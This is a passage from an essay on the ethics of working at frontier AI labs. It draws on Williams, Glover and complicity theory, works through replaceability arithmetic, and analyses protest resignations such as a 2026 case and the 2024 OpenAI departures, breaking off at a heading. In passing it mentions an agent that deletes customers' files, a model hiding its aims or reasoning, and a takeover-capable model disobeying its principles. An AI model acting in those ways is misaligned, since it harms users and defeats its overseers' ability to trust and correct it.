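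Kokotajlo says he repeatedly heard people at the labs argue that they should first gather power and credibility, and then use them for good, for example by pushing for better regulation. He calls this a moral debt. The company builds a technology that it admits is dangerous, and promises to make up for it later. As long as a competitor is still racing, the company can say it is too early to keep that promise.

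Anthropic could cite its embedded evaluators and its six-week delay as a first step toward making up for its part in the AI race, but it is a small step if the company's earlier models shortened that race by months.

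## Whether it is wrong to work at a frontier lab

If a company is wrong to build something it believes is dangerous, the people who build it presumably share the blame. How much they share depends on whether their work makes a catastrophe more likely, and on whether it is wrong to contribute even if somebody else would have done the same work. These two questions are easy to confuse, but an engineer could be certain that her resignation would change nothing and still think she ought not to help.

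Both questions are a problem for people who work at a lab even though they accept the argument for stopping, or find it plausible enough to worry about. Neither is pressing for someone who thinks the labs are right to build superintelligence now.

### A chemist named George

Philosophers were arguing about a similar problem with chemical weapons half a century ago. In *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from a 1973 book, Bernard Williams describes George, who has just finished a PhD in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job researching chemical warfare. George says he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples who will probably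 push the research harder.

Utilitarians judge an act by its total effect on everyone's wellbeing, so they have to tell George to take the job. His family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams doubts that this is right, let alone obvious. He thinks each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions, as opposed to other people's, and that utilitarianism leaves no room for this. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of lecture notes, calls the doctrine Williams rejects "negative responsibility". Under that doctrine, George would be responsible for his rival's research because he could have prevented it by taking the job. Williams also thinks the utilitarian calculation is incompatible with George's integrity, because it treats his opposition to chemical warfare as one more feeling to weigh.

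AI researchers often say they are in George's position. In the discussion of the 2023 appeal *Do you work at an AI lab?*, one participant put the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50% but still advised worried staff to stay. He argued that their replacements would probably be almost as good at capabilities research and care far less about the danger.

The comparison with George is weaker than it looks. He has hardly any other options, while someone a frontier lab wants to hire can usually find another well-paid job. George would also slow the research down because he dislikes it. A capabilities researcher who worries about extinction speeds up AI development as much as an equally good colleague who never thinks about it, unless her worries change what she does.

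Williams accepts that consequences can matter. In a companion example, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but offers to free the rest if a visitor named Jim will shoot one. Williams thinks Jim may be right to do it, and questions only whether this is obvious. A safety researcher who has good reason to think she can prevent a catastrophe from inside a lab is in a position closer to Jim's than to George's.

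### "If I don't, someone else will"

In a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers the excuse of a scientist who is about to start work on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country didn't do such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. Glover distinguishes this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

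Glover answers the claim about size by imagining 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate of 100 beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts about doing it again, so each takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit goes home believing he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person has caused a fraction of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

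In AI, each person's share of the harm can be large. Suppose 1,000 researchers together bring superintelligence forward by a year, and that safety researchers could have used that year to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Losing the year adds 80 million expected deaths, or 80,000 per researcher, though each has moved the date by only about nine hours. But the benefits can be divided in the same way. If superintelligence ended the 62 million deaths a year that worry Bostrom, each researcher could claim to have saved 62,000 people. Dividing the total shows that a small share of an enormous effect can matter, but not whether the effect is good or bad.

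Glover treats outcomes with a sharp threshold differently. In an election, a vote that doesn't change the winner has no effect on the result. Alignment may be similar, since researchers will either solve it in time or they won't. But nobody knows beforehand which nine hours will matter, so a researcher still has a small chance of deciding the outcome, and the expected effect is much the same.

None of this answers the scientist who says someone else would do the work if he refused. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, thinks it doesn't help to ask, as people often do, what would happen if everybody behaved like him. The scientist's rule is only that a qualified biologist may take a job making weapons when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it, and the world would be no worse if everyone followed that rule.

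Glover finds stronger reasons to refuse the job in its side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, which the other applicants may have no interest in doing. Accepting would make weapons work slightly more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, while refusing on principle would make it slightly less respectable and let him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He could also take the job and work as slowly as he can without getting fired, but Glover points out that this would require constant deceit, which is hard to confine to one part of his life.

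Glover admits that these considerations aren't always decisive. The excuse may hold for a scientist who is ignored, has a large family to support and can't find other work, but frontier researchers rarely fit that description.

### What complicity adds

Even if all the side effects cancelled out, many people would still feel that they shouldn't build superintelligence. Theories of complicity try to explain why. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own part made a difference. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part. The city would have burned even if any one of them had not flown. Kutz holds each airman accountable for the result because the airman intended to do his part in the raid.

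Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), put more weight on causes. To be complicit, a person must contribute to someone else's wrong, or at least do something that could have contributed. How much blame she deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how much she contributed, and how responsible she was for contributing. She is less responsible if she had little choice or didn't know what she was helping with. She can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, but it is worse if she shares it.

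They also think complicity can be justified. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, many of the killers fled to refugee camps across the border, took control of them and diverted food and medical aid. Doctors who treated the refugees were helping the killers regroup, although they hated what the killers had done. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other sections stayed on for months because the refugees needed treatment. The sections all knew the facts and had the same purpose, but disagreed about whether to leave.

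A pretraining researcher has few excuses on either account. She contributes directly to making models more capable, she has probably heard the warnings, and she and her employer are trying to build superintelligence. Nobody at the lab intends a catastrophe, but the argument for stopping is that imposing the risk is wrong, and she does intend to build the system that imposes it. Helping a drunk friend start his car is similarly wrong, even if nobody wants a crash.

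The case of an alignment researcher is harder to decide. Her work may reduce the risk as well as add to it, and she knows more about the danger than almost anyone. If her purpose is to limit the damage, and she would close the lab if she could, she resembles the doctors in the camps. If she wants her company to build superintelligence first, only more safely, she shares its project, and Kutz's account applies to her nearly as much as to the pretraining researcher. Two people running the same experiment could therefore differ in how complicit they are. Lepora and Goodin would see a smaller difference, because the two make the same contribution.

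A cafeteria worker contributes almost nothing to the models and intends only to make lunch. She needs the wage and may know little about what the company is building, and the lab could replace her within days. It would be absurd to hold her responsible for much, though a cook who owned shares and was proud of helping to bring about superintelligence would be slightly more involved. A job title can be a poor guide to how much someone contributes. A recruiter who never works on a model may contribute more than most engineers if he persuades ten pretraining researchers to join.

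### What a lab loses when someone leaves

To see how far replaceability excuses the pretraining researcher, let p be the chance that the lab fills her post and q the replacement's productivity as a fraction of hers. If she leaves, the lab keeps pq of her output on average and loses 1 − pq. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, it loses 0.28 of her output, and her nine hours in the earlier example fall to about two and a half.

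For many posts, those figures overstate how replaceable a worker is. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives advice on doing good through one's career, used to put a lot of weight on replaceability. Todd (2015), in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, explained why it had changed its mind. When someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often can't find a suitable substitute and leaves the post empty. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) adds that a job offer is evidence that the candidate is better than the next person on the list. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the labs are short of talent. For a senior researcher who knows why last year's big training run went wrong, p might be 0.5 and q might be 0.6, so the lab would lose 70% of her output.

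If the lab hires the replacement from a rival, the rival loses his work, so frontier AI as a whole slows down by more than the lab does. The table uses the original figures of 0.9 and 0.8 and measures everything in units of the departing researcher's output.

| Where the replacement came from | Loss to her lab | Loss to all frontier labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside frontier AI | 0.28 | 0.28 |
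| A rival lab, which tries to refill his post with the same odds from outside | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| A rival lab, which leaves his post empty | 0.28 | 1 |

In the last row, her lab shifts most of its loss onto the rival, and the field loses a full researcher. All of this assumes she stops doing frontier work. If she joins a competitor, her departure may not slow anything down.

AI agents change the calculation in two opposite ways. If agents could make up half of what the lab would otherwise lose, the loss would fall from 0.28 to 0.14, and it could keep falling as they take over more of the research. But if people are still needed to direct the agents, each person's decisions affect more work than before. If agents made both her and her replacement five times as productive, losing 0.28 of her output would set the lab back as much as losing 1.4 researchers did before it had agents. Claude sessions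 at Anthropic still spend most of their time waiting for people, which suggests the second effect is important now. That effect probably won't last if agents learn to set their own research directions.

The same sum has different implications for a safety researcher, because her departure removes protective work. The lab's loss of 0.28 makes everyone a little less safe if her research does more to lower the risk than to speed up AI, and a little safer if it does the opposite. A low chance of replacement makes her decision matter more, but it doesn't determine whether she should stay or leave.

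The best numerical argument for careful people staying at a lab is that their replacements might be worse at the protective parts of the job than at the commercial parts. Suppose her replacement is as good as she is at making models pleasant to use, but only 30% as good at spotting dangerous behaviour. If the lab has a 90% chance of filling the post, then on average it loses 73% of her protective work and only 10% of her commercial work when she leaves.

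She can keep working on safety elsewhere. Suppose she is 70% as productive at a nonprofit, where she has no access to the lab's unreleased models. If her replacement is 80% as good as she was and comes from outside the field, the lab keeps 72% of her work on average and the nonprofit gains 70%, so there is 42% more protective work than before. If the lab instead hires the replacement from a similar nonprofit, where he also had less access, total protective work falls by 8% of what she produced at the lab. Whether she should leave may therefore depend on how many good safety researchers are looking for work.

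80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model, so it doesn't base its argument on this kind of calculation. It also says there is a strong common-sense case against doing work you believe is harmful, even if someone else would do it, and Williams would probably agree.

### The case for joining

Labs have stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators than safety researchers can easily get elsewhere, according to 80,000 Hours. An outside researcher who wants to know whether a new model hides its reasoning may have to wait for its release, when the lab has already been using it for months. Someone inside could find out while the company can still retrain the model or decide not to use it.

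Staff may also influence decisions, for example by writing safety policies. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, a set of rules published in 2023 for handling more dangerous models, seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar ones. But it also says that the hope of changing a company's culture shouldn't be a big reason for joining, and that speaking up often won't make a difference or could backfire. Its later page for people already at the labs, *What should you do next?*, tells them that they have rare influence which may soon disappear, though two of its three examples are people who went on to use their influence elsewhere.

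Its advice on taking such a job amounts to "it's complicated". It recommends considering work on alignment, governance, safety policies and information security, which includes stopping thieves from copying a model. It advises against most other jobs, including sales, fundraising and human resources, unless the applicant is very confident in the company's leaders. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI, though it allows exceptions.

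That article dates from 2023, and 80,000 Hours last revised it substantially in August 2024. It treats training after the pretraining stage as less likely to accelerate AI, which is out of date because labs now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning. A reader following its advice today could take a job in that area thinking it was fairly harmless. 80,000 Hours also discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. Readers should know about this connection, though it doesn't make the advice wrong, and the advice hardly promotes Anthropic.

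The most candid defence comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent about seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, mostly studying the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and principles. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) writes that advanced AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow Anthropic to build it. He supports a good global version of the campaigners' ban, though he hadn't signed the Statement on Superintelligence because he was unsure about its requirement for public support.

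He went anyway because he thought the job might be the best way for him to help. He believes Anthropic does more good than harm, largely because a frontier company can study dangerous models, share what it finds and push for regulation. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He is less sure of this than he would like, and admits that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise have been doing.

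Carlsmith also says he might be right to work at Anthropic even if the company were harmful overall. He accepts that a new employee should by default expect to strengthen whatever the company is already doing, so joining a harmful company is usually harmful. But a particular person's work can have the opposite effect. A doctor in a badly run prison, for example, may help the prisoners a great deal without making the prison worse. Carlsmith thinks several people he knows at AI companies are in this position, though he offers this only as an intuition. He leaves open some hard questions about when it is permissible to work for a harmful institution.

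Such benefits are uncertain even in his own job. One objection, which he gives some weight, is that a model dangerous enough to take over the world would probably be disobeying its written principles, so better principles wouldn't help. He still thinks the work is worth trying. He also distrusts any plan that depends on Anthropic doing the right thing at crippling commercial cost. The company's six-week delay a year later was a real sacrifice, but far from crippling.

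In Ben and Lawrence's *Debate*, a public debate in which the speakers argued randomly assigned sides, Ben defended lab work and set a lower bar for its expected benefit. He said that even a 10% chance of preventing the catastrophe would be enough, provided the person could describe concretely how her work would do it. He compared her to the people who made the atomic bomb safer to handle during the Manhattan Project. He also said that a few careful people might restrain a dangerous organisation, but that if they supplied half its labour they would be running it. He suggested that opponents of a project should make up no more than about 5% of its resources.

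This is awkward for Anthropic, which has recruited heavily among people who fear superintelligence. Each of them can reasonably believe that one more careful person would help, but together they have helped build one of the leading frontier labs.

### The case against

Critics doubt that a safety researcher can keep her work separate from a lab's main product, which is more capable AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made chatbots much easier to sell. Tests for dangerous abilities can become targets that engineers train models to reach. If researchers learned how networks work internally, their colleagues could use that knowledge to train networks more efficiently. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* makes several of these arguments, and adds that colleagues who hear about a dangerous capability may be inspired to build it.

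Safety work can also bring a release forward without improving capabilities. Suppose a company is holding back a coding agent because it occasionally deletes customers' files. The alignment team fixes the problem in a month instead of four. Customers get a better product, and the company gets three more months of revenue, which it spends on chips for the next model. If the fix also works on more capable systems, it may have been worth getting the next model sooner. If it works only on this product, the team has mostly helped the company grow.

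But some safety work has no obvious commercial use, and some can cost a company money. A researcher who shows that a model is hiding its aims may delay its launch. A security engineer who prevents the model from being stolen is useful whatever one thinks of the company, and 80,000 Hours guesses that this is true even at an irresponsible one. It also guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall, though it acknowledges much controversy over which projects do. The critics are right that one can't judge a particular job by the label "safety", but they haven't shown that safety work as a whole does more harm than good.

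The worry about respectability goes back to Glover's scientist. A lab that employs well-known critics of superintelligence looks more careful than one that employs none, and politicians may trust it more than they should. Carlsmith accepts that his job sends some such signal, and he tried to correct it by publishing his disagreements with Anthropic. He also arranged to write freely about AI as long as he made it clear that he wasn't speaking for the company, which wanted to approve only what he wrote about his work there. This helps with people who read his essays, but most people will see only that a man who fears extinction chose to work at Anthropic.

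Influence inside a lab is hard to gain and keep. A newcomer who wants to steer the company first has to reach a senior position in an organisation with strong reasons to move quickly. Then she has to oppose that haste without coming to share the reasons for it, and keep her position despite the reaction. In the debate, Lawrence argued that people who plan to gain power now and use it later tend to keep waiting for a better moment. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, claims that working at a lab corrupts people's judgement. Even a researcher whose judgement stays sound may lose her access by speaking up too early, or wait until it is too late to change the company's course.

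Ben thought some people could protect themselves by letting three trusted outsiders make them quit by majority vote. Lawrence doubted that many would agree to this, or that a lab would hire them if they did. He would make exceptions for researchers who needed a lab's private models or unusual amounts of computing power, were free to choose their own projects, and could resist money and peer pressure, but he thought almost nobody met all those conditions.

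Critics also say that people who leave could work on AI risk at government institutes, universities or nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, since someone who can get a job at a frontier lab is usually good enough to work at one of these. Ben thought this was true of only a few people. He guessed that the labs employed about 100 safety researchers and 100 policy researchers, and didn't believe the independent organisations could take in that many. Most would end up at ordinary technology or trading firms. That would be a loss if they had been doing useful safety work, but if they had been making superintelligence more likely, even doing no work at all would be better.

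### What each side would have to show

A capabilities researcher who accepts the argument for stopping has the hardest job to defend. She would have to show that her company will use its lead to make everyone safer, and that this outweighs the time her work takes away from safety research. It isn't enough that a rival would build superintelligence anyway, or that someone else would fill her position. If she can't show that the benefit outweighs the lost time, applying the figure of 0.28 lowers the estimate of the harm she does, but not to zero. If the objection is that she is complicit, that reduction may not count at all.

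A safety researcher has to show that her work lowers the risk by more than it raises it by speeding up the company, and that she couldn't do nearly as much good elsewhere. She should be able to name an experiment that needs the lab's unreleased models, or a decision that her findings could change, rather than speak generally about access. She should also be able to say what would make her leave, since otherwise she will have trouble telling whether she is waiting for the right moment or has just got used to the job.

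Opponents who argue from consequences have to show that these same jobs do harm. The fact that one famous alignment method helped to sell chatbots doesn't show that monitoring agents or guarding a model does harm. Opponents also have to show that the people who leave would do something more useful, or that their absence would slow the lab enough to make up for the lost protection.

Opponents who argue that working at a lab makes researchers complicit don't need any of these estimates, but they have to convince people that the company is doing something wrong and not merely dangerous. In the case of an alignment researcher, they also have to explain why trying to make the project safer doesn't justify taking part in it. The split within Médecins Sans Frontières suggests that people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether it does.

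The disagreement about influence can be at least partly tested against evidence. Labs know how often a safety team's findings have delayed a launch or changed or stopped a training run, but outsiders mostly see the cases that companies choose to publicise. If the embedded evaluators published a full count of these cases, someone deciding whether to join could check how often people in that job had changed anything.

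## What resignations have changed

Outsiders rarely see what a researcher changes by staying at a lab, but they can see a public resignation and the reactions to it. It is still hard to tell what the resignation caused, because by the time one person leaves in protest, many others usually share the worry, and some would have acted anyway.

### How leaving could help

A resignation could reduce the danger in at least five ways. The lab loses a worker, and outsiders learn from someone who has seen the work up close. Colleagues who have kept quiet about their doubts find out that others share them. Politicians start paying attention, and the person who leaves can do more useful work elsewhere.

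A lab rarely loses much work when only one person quits. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes Robert O'Callahan, who quit Google because his team was working on chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Google can presumably find other chip designers. The loss grows if one departure prompts others, and some evidence suggests that quitting spreads. Will Felps, Terence Mitchell and colleagues (2009) studied 45 branches of a bank and 1,038 departments of a hospitality company, and found that people were more likely to quit if their co-workers were looking for other jobs. But those were ordinary departures, and protest resignations may not spread through an AI lab the same way.

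Outsiders have more reason to believe someone who gives something up by leaving. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but Zvi reports in *AI #195* that he has pledged to donate his equity. Giving up that much money is good evidence that he is sincere, though much weaker evidence that he is right.

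Outsiders may learn very little from one resignation, because the labs employ so many people. Suppose there are 2,000 frontier researchers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in public protest in a given year if the danger is moderate, and a 2 in 1,000 chance if it is severe. The probability that at least one resigns that year is then 86% in the moderate case and 98% in the severe case. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of severe danger should raise that to only about 22% on learning that at least one researcher had resigned. Exactly ten resignations would raise it to about 97%, but only if the ten had decided independently, which they probably wouldn't have.

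Coxon also told people what his colleagues believed, and some of them publicly confirmed it. That gave outsiders more information than his resignation alone.

### Hirschman's warning

Leaving could also make things worse. The most worried people might go first, which would shrink safety teams and leave nobody to object. People who quit might also start a competing lab.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) grew partly out of a puzzle about Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad even though lorries were taking its customers. Hirschman concluded that the competition helped keep it bad, because the customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, and they were also the people most likely to complain. The lost revenue mattered little because the government covered the railway's losses.

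A lab could end up in a similar position. When an alignment researcher leaves, the company may lose very little revenue and its managers may avoid an argument. Losing a pretraining researcher like Coxon does more to set back what the company is trying to produce. In a half-joking essay about Coxon, Alberto predicts that the enthusiasts will rush ahead once the people slowing a company down have left.

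Hirschman also saw that an organization can still harm people after they leave it. A shopper who changes bakeries no longer has to eat the old bakery's bread, but a researcher who quits Anthropic would still die if its superintelligence killed everyone. That gives her a reason to fight the company's plans, from inside or outside, but it can also give her an excuse to stay. Writing during the Vietnam War, Hirschman observed that officials who opposed a policy could persuade themselves that the worse it became, the more the government needed them to restrain it.

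How much a resignation weakens protest inside a lab depends on whether the person says why they are leaving. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how the behaviour of a whole crowd can depend on one person. Suppose his model applies to ten worried researchers at a lab. Ann will speak up even if nobody else does. Bill will speak up once one other person has, Carla once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. If Bill is still at the lab when Ann speaks, all ten end up speaking. If he has already quit without saying why, Ann speaks alone, because Carla is waiting for two people. If he quit and publicly explained why, and his colleagues count that as speaking up, Carla joins after Ann and the rest follow.

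| What Bill does | Who speaks up |
| --- | --- |
| Stays at the lab | All ten |
| Leaves without saying why | Only Ann |
| Leaves and publicly says why | All ten, counting Bill |

If Bill leaves quietly, Carla hears only Ann speak up and stays silent, as does everyone after her, but if he leaves loudly, Carla hears two people and the chain continues. Real researchers don't have such exact thresholds, and they may give less weight to someone who no longer has a job to lose. But the example suggests that quiet departures by worried people do the most to stop others from speaking up.

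Hirschman later found a case in which exit had helped voice. In 1989, as thousands of East Germans escaped to the West through Hungary, people who had stayed behind began marching for reform, some chanting "We're staying here". Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim (2003) compared East German counties and found that protest rose with emigration up to a point and then fell. They attributed the fall to the loss of the networks people needed to organise. A few departures from a lab might likewise embolden the remaining critics, while a mass departure could leave too few of them to organise.

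### How far Coxon's post reached

Coxon's resignation is the best test of these ideas so far. He announced it on 8 September 2026, and *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure probably counts views, and one person can view a post several times. Within about a week the count had passed 170 million, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. By comparison, Jan Leike's 2024 post about leaving OpenAI drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February reached about 1 million in two days.

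Lichtenberg (2026), who makes those comparisons in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thinks Coxon's argument was much the same as theirs and that the public had changed. When Leike left, hardly anyone was campaigning against data centres. Opinion turned in February and March 2026, and by September two polls put opposition to a local data centre at 71% or higher. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that the labs were worried about public hostility before the latest warnings from Anthropic staff.

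This convincingly explains why people were ready to listen, but the messages differed more than Lichtenberg acknowledges. Leike complained that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety, which sounds like an internal company dispute. Coxon said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone, a claim that could alarm even readers with no interest in OpenAI's priorities.

Lichtenberg also points out that a huge audience isn't evidence that a claim is true. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. True claims can spread this way too. A cascade can start for fairly arbitrary reasons, such as which accounts shared a post first, so someone planning a resignation today couldn't count on the same response.

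### The reaction inside the labs

Coxon's posts contained little that was new to people at Anthropic. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote in a group chat quoted in Isaac and Conger's *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*. Another wrote that it was good that Coxon had taken the group chat public. More than 1,000 staff at the frontier labs had also signed the July letter, so many of them already knew that others shared their doubts, and Granovetter's chain had started before Coxon spoke.

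Coxon prompted people to speak publicly. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks responded to his posts within a day or so. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. Because these statements were direct replies, they are among the effects easiest to attribute to Coxon. But the people who made them were already worried, so he can't take credit for their opinions.

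Some AI workers also began urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards, six people told Isaac and Conger. This went further than the July letter, which asked for tools to slow development. Many workers saw the attention on Coxon as a chance to call for more caution, so he probably affected at least the timing of their requests.

### What the companies did

At a staff meeting that week, Sam Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

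The policy changes at Anthropic and OpenAI followed earlier decisions in which Coxon had no part, though the sequence makes it look as if a junior researcher changed both companies' policies within a week. According to Lichtenberg, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic had already signed the July letter. Huamani reported that both companies had paused some evaluations after the summer's security incidents while they added monitoring and other safeguards. OpenAI told Ghaffary that it had also slowed parts of its model development and paused some internal training.

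Coxon may have affected when Amodei published and how quickly Altman agreed with him. When millions of people have just heard one of his own researchers call for a slowdown, a chief executive can more easily call for one himself and may find it harder to say nothing. This is plausible, but the public record can't confirm it. Amodei could have finished most of the essay before Coxon resigned, or written all of it in response.

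Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons to reassure people about safety, whether or not anyone resigned, and to keep releasing products. Zvi reports that Anthropic's offering went ahead in November, soon after it released Claude Fable 5.2, and that OpenAI and Google had new models out too. Campaigners called a protest at Anthropic for the day of the offering. Coxon did not visibly slow the release of frontier models.

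After Coxon resigned, Anthropic decided to admit embedded evaluators and delay its next model, which went some way towards what he wanted. But the decisions also followed from concerns its leaders already had about the Hugging Face attack and accelerating research. His resignation was therefore not the only cause, though the public reaction may have made a difference.

### Washington

Politicians responded quickly. On 9 September, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce his bill to ban superintelligence. The same day, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for a special session of Congress, according to Ghaffary. Senator Ted Cruz, also a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell".

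Sanders was already working on the bill when Coxon resigned. Its House sponsor, Greg Casar, had become worried about extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to Zvi. The resignation gave both men a much larger audience for a position they already held.

Coxon's resignation may have mattered more to politicians who hadn't thought much about the subject. Nate Soares, who had spent years trying to interest lawmakers, told New York Magazine that a meeting he had arranged with one representative grew to include at least six, who asked basic questions such as how much time was left. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. The rise can't be attributed to Coxon alone, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra days before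 he resigned, and Amodei's essay appeared days afterwards.

None of this attention has produced a binding law. Understanding AI noted that the House had just begun a seven-week recess, so legislation before the new year looked unlikely from the start. On 5 October, Coxon testified to the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its present path, according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). The council would hardly have invited an unknown former pretraining researcher, so his appearance was almost certainly due to his post, but a city council has little power over what labs train.

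### Was it a publicity campaign?

Sceptics attribute Coxon's influence to good publicity. The announcement coincided with an exclusive in the Wall Street Journal, which foreign outlets such as Reporter.gr relayed (*Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). AI safety researchers at nonprofits then quickly spread his statements. Hindustan Times reports that some of these nonprofits have funders connected to effective altruism, and that AI enthusiasts describe the resignation as part of a coordinated plot to get regulation favouring the biggest companies.

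Coxon says he decided on his own to leave the industry and only then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. He also says the size of the response surprised him. His account is compatible with a well-organised announcement but not with a plot to make him resign. Accusing two of the biggest companies of gambling with everyone's lives shortly before they sold shares would also be a strange way to try to help them.

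Preparation also helped make the resignation effective. If Coxon had left without speaking out, as he first planned, almost nobody outside Anthropic would have noticed. Talking to a newspaper let a reporter question him, and contacts in AI safety could help his words reach people who had never heard of him. An employee who exposes a dangerous drug might also consult a lawyer and call a journalist first, and nobody would take that preparation as evidence that the drug was safe.

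But preparation can't explain most of the difference in reach. Timing, the message and luck probably mattered more. Zoë Hitzig explained her resignation from OpenAI in the New York Times, and David Robinson explained his in The Atlantic. Both must have planned their essays carefully, but neither seems to have caused anything like the same reaction.

The publicity also made some readers suspicious. When TIME magazine put the subject on its cover and featured Coxon, one reader called the coverage a "psyop" and another said it looked paid for, according to Mint's *Time Magazine's ‘AI Tipping Point’ cover sparks debate online*. A few angry readers don't show what the public thinks, but people who already suspect a campaign will take new interviews as further proof.

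### OpenAI after the 2024 departures

The departures from OpenAI in 2024 are a better test of Hirschman's warning, because several of those who left worked on the same problem. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

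Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share of computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work into other research groups. John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over the company's alignment research, left for Anthropic in August. Around the same time, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI working on the long-term safety of AGI had left.

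This looks a lot like the Nigerian railway. The people most likely to object left one after another, and OpenAI kept releasing models. Sutskever and Leike's exit probably weakened the opposition inside the company, but that opposition was already losing. OpenAI had apparently failed to provide the computing power it promised while they were still there to demand it. If two team leaders, one of them a co-founder, couldn't get the chips, it's doubtful that staying would have given their team much more influence.

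The departures did achieve some things. OpenAI set up a new safety committee on its board that month, though Altman was initially one of its members. The attention also helped end the company's non-disparagement terms. William Saunders, who had resigned from the Superalignment team earlier that year, told a Senate committee that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. Resignations can also influence colleagues long afterward. Coxon, who was at OpenAI at the time, later told the Wall Street Journal that he took note when safety staff left, including Kokotajlo, but he didn't say that their example made him resign, and he stayed in the industry for another two years.

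### Leaving to found a rival

Some departures have sped up the AI race. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Anthropic published safety rules that other labs imitated, but it also became one of the strongest competitors at the frontier, which put more pressure on OpenAI.

Sutskever followed a similar path in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, when he and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence. They said a safe superintelligence would be the company's only product, which was meant to protect it from commercial pressure. It raised $1 billion within three months, and by April 2025 investors valued it at about $32 billion. The company can take its time while it has no product to sell, but its investors will eventually want a return. People who think nobody should build superintelligence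 yet would also have preferred that Sutskever not start the company.

Whether Anthropic's founders made the world safer by leaving OpenAI depends on what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic as a competitor. It might have moved more slowly, or Google might have become its main rival and pushed it just as hard. People who think careful people should be at the frontier can count Anthropic as a success, but for those who want everyone to stop, it is probably the clearest case of a departure backfiring.

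Rival labs also make it easier to leave without really protesting. Hirschman noticed that competing companies can keep exchanging unhappy customers, each losing some critics and gaining others, so that none has to improve. AI labs do something similar with staff. Alberto mentions that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic, while Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk, went from Anthropic to OpenAI. Leike and Coxon both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, though Coxon then left the industry.

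### Protest resignations in government

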